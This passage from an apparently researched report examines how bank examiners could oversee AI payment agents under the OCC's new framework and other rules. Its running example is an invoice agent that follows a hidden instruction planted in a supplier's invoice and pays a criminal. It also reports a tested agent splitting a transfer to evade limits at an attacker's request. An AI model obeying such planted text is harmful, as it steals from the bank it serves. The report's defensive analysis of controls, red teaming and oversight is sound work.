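After the components, the document gives what the OCC calls an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers, followed by a glossary. The agency plans to update the document regularly. It disclosed that AI helped prepare the text, which a person then reviewed, edited and approved.

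### Ranking agents by what they could do

SR 26-2 excludes simple software that follows fixed rules, however much money the software moves. In its new framework, the OCC suggests that a bank classify its uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do, how closely people oversee the system, and "transfer of agency", which roughly means how much the bank lets the system decide and do on its own. Technical sophistication doesn't decide the rating. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

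This suits the invoice agent much better than SR 26-2's measure of materiality, under which the agent ranked below a mortgage model. Morrison Foerster lists factors a bank could consider, including whether it can reverse a decision, how much autonomy the system has and how broad the system's permissions are. The invoice agent can edit every supplier's record, and a payment to a thief is hard to reverse.

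The OCC's example also leaves out how easily an outsider could cause harm. A sentence hidden in an invoice could redirect a language model agent but not rules-based software, so the two systems differ in this as well as in how much harm they could do. Morrison Foerster's list doesn't expressly include who can write the text an agent reads. An examiner could raise this under "provenance", which is on the list, but would have to know about the attack already.

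A bigger weakness is that human oversight can lower an agent's risk rating. If an employee approves every payment the invoice agent prepares, the bank could place the agent in a lower tier and then apply weaker controls. That is safe only if the employee catches the payments that shouldn't be made. Canada's method avoids this problem because it rates the risk before counting any controls.

### The components that bear on manipulation

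Morrison Foerster explains that a bank may document an agent's permitted use by recording which data and systems the agent can access, what actions it could take and when a person must review or suspend it. A bank that did this for the invoice agent would have to record that the agent can edit supplier records, which Canada's minimum inventory has no field for. The bank may also update the record after a material change, which should reveal when a developer has given the agent a new tool.

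The record may also state who can invoke the agent. That is a useful control on employees and other software, but the criminal can reach the invoice agent without invoking it, because an employee invokes the agent and it then reads the criminal's invoice. The bank would need to add a list of everyone who can supply text that the agent reads.

The cybersecurity component is the most relevant to prompt injection. Banks may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tool access as part of its "attack surface", all the points where an attacker could get in or do harm. Security teams often concentrate on flaws in code, and the invoice agent may have none. Under this broader view, its permission to edit supplier records is a weakness, and removing that permission improves security even though the model remains just as easy to redirect.

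The framework distinguishes a human in the loop from a human "on the loop", who monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The BNY executive who oversees nine digital employees seems closer to being on the loop. That person's practical ability to intervene depends on the action. They could restore a supplier record that an agent had changed, but they couldn't recall an instant payment. A source told GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, that people can ignore a flawed recommendation, but a flawed action "may already be in motion before anyone catches it".

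Morrison Foerster's summary of performance monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. This addresses a weakness of ordinary model validation, where one theft among 10,000 invoices hardly changes the error rate. To detect such a theft, the bank has to decide in advance which rare events to count. For the invoice agent, these would include changes to supplier accounts, payments to accounts the bank has never used, and attempts to use a tool the current job doesn't need.

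The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. This could compound the problem with risk ratings. An agent rated low-risk because a person approves its payments might also get only light tests. The bank would then rely on the approver without knowing how often the model follows a planted instruction. The Systemic Risk Centre stated more firmly in its 2025 paper that finding vulnerabilities such as indirect prompt injection requires red teaming, which means deliberately attacking the system.

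The framework also restores part of what SR 26-2 removed. According to Morrison Foerster, some model risk principles "may be instructive" for agents if the bank adapts them to systems that give varying answers and that suppliers update continuously. An examiner could reasonably ask for effective challenge on that basis, seven months after the agencies excluded agents from the guidance that describes it.

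For more consequential or autonomous agents, a bank may document and test how it would detect, contain and suspend a failing agent, then recover. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* reported on a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bankers in the first half of 2026. When asked where their bank was least prepared for AI risk, 34% chose kill switches and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline adds the two figures and overstates the result, because a bank can have a kill switch and still consider it the weakest part of its preparations. Even so, these bankers seem unsure that they could stop an agent promptly.

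The resilience component may also cover outside agents that use the bank's channels, such as a customer's personal agent. Resilience plans usually concern keeping a bank's services running, but these agents also pose other risks. An examiner should also ask whether the bank delays a first payment to a new payee, since that would protect a customer whose agent had read a fake bill.

### What force the framework has

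Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the framework sets no expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards. The OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. An examiner who finds that strangers can edit a bank's supplier records through its invoice agent can't cite the framework as a standard the bank has broken. To compel a fix, the examiner would need another basis, such as the safety and soundness standards or the August rule on unsafe practices.

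Guidance can still have a strong effect on banks. According to a commentary in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although the agencies had issued it as guidance. The OCC has tried harder this time to keep the framework from working as a rule. But banks know that examiners have it, and Morrison Foerster tells its clients that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider. A bank that expects examiners to ask about an agent's permissions has a reason to review them beforehand.

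A bank's size affects how much an examiner can do. The OCC tells examiners to adapt their work to each bank's size and complexity, so a community bank should get a simpler review, even though it might rent the same invoice agent as a large bank. Suppose this bank has $500 million of assets and earns 1% on them, or $5 million a year. A $2 million theft would take 40% of its annual profit. An examiner could show likely material harm much more easily there than at a bank that earns $5 billion, although a small bank's agent probably handles smaller sums.

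### What other authorities have told examiners and banks

The Federal Reserve seems to have published no equivalent of the OCC's framework, but its examiners also ask about AI. In a June report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Reuters cited three people familiar with the examinations who said both agencies were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. A central concern was whether AI tools could reach or infer data beyond their authorised limits. Examiners also asked about kill switches, who had the authority to intervene, and how a bank would leave a supplier after a safety breach.

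These are good questions about an agent that exceeds its authority. But a manipulated invoice agent can pay a criminal without exceeding its authority, so a bank could truthfully answer that the agent stays within its limits and still lose money. The examiner also has to ask whether those limits are too wide.

The OCC's warnings to banks earlier in the year were mostly about attackers who use AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes a May report in which the agency warned that AI makes fraud easier and increases the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of cyber attacks. But a criminal can send a white-text invoice to manipulate a bank's agent without using AI.

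Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk AI. That is sensible if supervisors judge an agent's risk by what it can do and who can write to it. If they judge it by the importance of the business task, an agent that pays cleaning bills could look low-risk. In June, Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve had closed or downgraded some of its outstanding criticisms of banks because they didn't fit its new principles, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2026). A warning about an agent that hasn't yet lost any money might be closed or downgraded too.

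A search in early December found no agent guidance issued by the FDIC alone. State regulators have their own playbook of examiner questions and risk tiers, which Pape described in September.

New York's Department of Financial Services has a stronger tool in Part 500, its binding cybersecurity regulation. Part 500 matters for agents because BNY's main bank has a New York charter, so the department and the Federal Reserve supervise it, not the OCC. The regulation requires firms to limit users' access to what their jobs need and to run penetration tests at least once a year. Its definition of a cybersecurity event includes attempts to "misuse" an information system, which describes a planted invoice more clearly than the EU's reporting threshold, which mentions only access.

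In October 2024, the department wrote to firms about AI and cybersecurity, applying the existing regulation to AI without adding requirements. Much of the letter was about criminals who use AI, for example to imitate an executive's voice, but the department also asked firms to train staff to defend the firms' own AI systems. An examiner could use Part 500 to ask why the invoice agent's login has more access than its job needs. But the regulation predates banks' use of agents, and a bank could pass an annual penetration test in which nobody tried to redirect an agent.

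For banks that want more detail, the Treasury published an AI risk framework with 230 control objectives, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. A questionnaire helps each bank gauge how far it has adopted AI, so it can skip controls it doesn't need yet. The Treasury's framework is a resource for banks, while the OCC's is written for examiners, and neither makes these controls compulsory.

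### What a redirected agent could still do

If the bank adds limits to the invoice agent and the model still follows the criminal's hidden instruction, the damage depends on which limits the bank chose.

| Control | What it prevents | What the criminal could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't edit supplier records | Payments to an account number the criminal has substituted | Make the agent overpay a real supplier, pay a bill twice or accept false bills from a supplier the criminal controls |
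| The agent can't email anyone outside the bank | Theft of invoices and messages by email | Put a false statement in the agent's report to staff |
| No single payment may exceed $10,000 | One very large theft | Split the theft into many smaller payments |
| Payments to recently changed accounts may not exceed $5,000 a day in total | A large theft within a few days | Take $5,000 a day until someone notices |
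| Two employees approve each payment | Thefts that either employee would spot | Get past both, if they check the same altered record |

Removing the invoice agent's permission to edit records limits the damage most. The remaining harm is mostly easier to repair, because a bank that overpays a real supplier knows who has the money. But the bank also has to check which other agents the invoice agent can send text to. If the invoice agent passes an invoice to a second agent that can edit records, the hidden instruction might work on that agent instead.

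Limits on single payments are weak because an attacker can split a theft into smaller payments. One agent in the FinVault tests divided a transfer into ten parts when an attacker asked it to. A limit on total payments is better but has to allow for normal business. The invoice agent pays $20 million a year, or about $80,000 per working day, and on busy days it might need to pay $300,000. A daily limit of $300,000 would let a criminal steal up to that much in one day.

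Few legitimate payments go to recently changed accounts, so the bank can set a much lower daily limit on payments to them. The largest possible loss is the daily limit multiplied by the number of working days before someone notices the theft. At $5,000 a day, a theft that lasted 15 working days would cost at most $75,000. Halving either the limit or the time to notice would halve that maximum.

All these limits have to be in the payment software or the tools. A system prompt that tells the agent never to pay more than $10,000 may make an attack less likely to work, but the model could still follow the criminal's instruction. Deloitte also warns that misconfigured permissions could lead to unauthorised access or unintended changes. A bank therefore needs to try the forbidden actions and confirm that the software blocks them, rather than rely on a list of permissions.

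### Would the person who approves the payment notice?

Deloitte warns, based on its judgement as a consultancy rather than on measurements, that employees may trust an agent too much and start to approve its work without properly checking it, particularly when there is a lot of it. There seems to be little published evidence on bank employees who approve agents' payments, so the most useful experiments come from medicine.

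In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI, a language model's advice on six cases. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Because the errors affected only half the cases, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large.

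In an earlier experiment on whether experience helps, Dratsch and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) showed radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when the rating was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time when the rating was wrong.

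A person approving payments would probably do worse than the doctors in these studies. The doctors had the patient's details or the scan itself and could reach their own conclusion. In the invoice example, the approver sees only paperwork that agrees with the altered record, so even a very careful employee would have no reason to refuse. The evidence is also indirect because a wrong diagnosis is harder to spot than a wrong account number, and a clerk with the right information might do better than a doctor.

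A second approver adds less protection when both approvers look at the same altered record, because they will tend to miss the same false payments. If each approver catches 60% of false payments and they work independently, together they miss 16%, but that share could rise as high as 40% if they miss the same ones. Replacing the second person with another agent that uses the same language model could be even worse, because the planted text might redirect that agent too.

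Volume makes the approver's job harder. The payment service in the earlier example prepared 8,000 payments a day, of which 20 went to the criminal. If an approver spent 30 seconds on each payment, the bank would need about nine people. Each would see about two false payments among almost 900 a day, and people who almost never find anything wrong tend to stop looking closely.

The bank would do better to have staff review fewer payments and check them properly. In the same example, about 40 honest payments a day went to recently changed accounts, so with the criminal's 20 there would be 60 to check. At five minutes per phone call, that is five hours of work, which one employee could do. The call gives the employee information from outside the agent, which a 30-second review of the agent's paperwork doesn't.

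A bank can also measure how often its approvers catch bad payments. Airport security software occasionally shows screeners false images of weapons to keep them alert and to record how many they find. A bank could add 100 false payments to its approvers' queue over a few months, with a safeguard to stop any they approve. If the approvers caught 60, the bank would know that their catch rate was probably between 50% and 70%, and it could stop treating their approval as a reason to rate the agent low risk.

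### Do examiners already have the tools?

Harker, the former Philadelphia Fed president, thinks examiners are already equipped to oversee banks' AI, and one existing tool supports his view. The OCC's *Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program* (2023) gives examiners a structured way to find cybersecurity risks, based on the five functions in NIST's cybersecurity framework: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An examiner could apply all five to the invoice agent without a new document, by finding out what the agent can reach, what limits it, how the bank would notice a theft, who would stop it and how the bank would repair its records.

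Examiners can also see evidence that the public can't, including the results of attack tests. In July 2026, the three federal agencies agreed on how to handle "highly sensitive" material in examinations. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) lists detailed penetration test results as an example. Bank managers identify what they consider highly sensitive, and the agencies decide whether to add precautions. But the agencies keep access to the material throughout the examination, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). They also promise to tell affected banks within 72 hours if they discover a material breach of confidential supervisory information.

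Banks have good reason to want these precautions. An intrusion into the OCC's own email took nearly two years to identify and stop, according to Citizen Portal's summary of testimony. A file of attacks that work on a bank's payment agent would be useful to a thief, so an examiner might ask to see the full results at the bank and keep only a summary.

Time is a more serious limit. Examinations involve teams of up to a dozen people and can last six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Ten examiners who spent eight weeks at a bank would have 400 working days in total. If they spent a tenth of that on agents and each agent took two days, they could review 20. BNY counted 134 digital employees in its annual report, and its staff have built many more agents. Examiners therefore have to choose which agents to review, and the bank's own risk ratings will probably guide their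 choice. They may not ask about the invoice agent if the bank has rated it low-risk.

*Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*, by the accounting firm BNN, tells banks to expect examiners to ask questions such as who owns AI governance. The American Banker commentary predicts more searching questions about how the bank tests and monitors its agents and who provides effective challenge. A bank could answer the governance question perfectly and still have an invoice agent that follows instructions from outsiders.

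Harker is therefore right that examiners can find the weakness with the tools they have. They won't have time to review many of the agents, though, and they are less well equipped to make a bank fix the weakness before it causes a loss. The OCC's framework helps them choose which agents to review because it directs attention to consequences and permissions, but it doesn't give them any more power.

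### Questions about the invoice agent

An examiner with a day to spend on the invoice agent could put these questions to the bank:

1. Who outside the bank can write text that the agent reads, including text in attachments and tool descriptions?
2. If a criminal controlled the agent, how much money could they take before anyone noticed, and how did the bank work that out?
3. Which limits does software outside the model enforce, and which exist only in the system prompt?
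4. Can the agent change any record that employees later use to check its work?
5. What information does the approver have that didn't come from the agent? How many payments do they approve in an hour, and how many false ones did they catch in the last test?
6. Who has attacked the agent, how many attempts did they make, and could they revise their attacks after each failure?
7. Have the model, system prompt or tools changed since those tests?
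8. Which rare events set off an alert, and who receives it?
9. Who can switch the agent off at night, how long did that take in the last drill, and who would then pay the bills?
10. How long does the bank keep the exact text that the agent read?

The bank could answer most of these questions with documents, but the examiner would learn more from a demonstration. Staff could hide an instruction in a supplier's invoice to change the supplier's account details, then give the invoice to a copy of the agent that can't make real payments while the examiner watches. If the copy ignored the instruction, staff could make it request the change anyway, as though the attack had worked. The examiner would then see whether anything outside the model stopped the payment.
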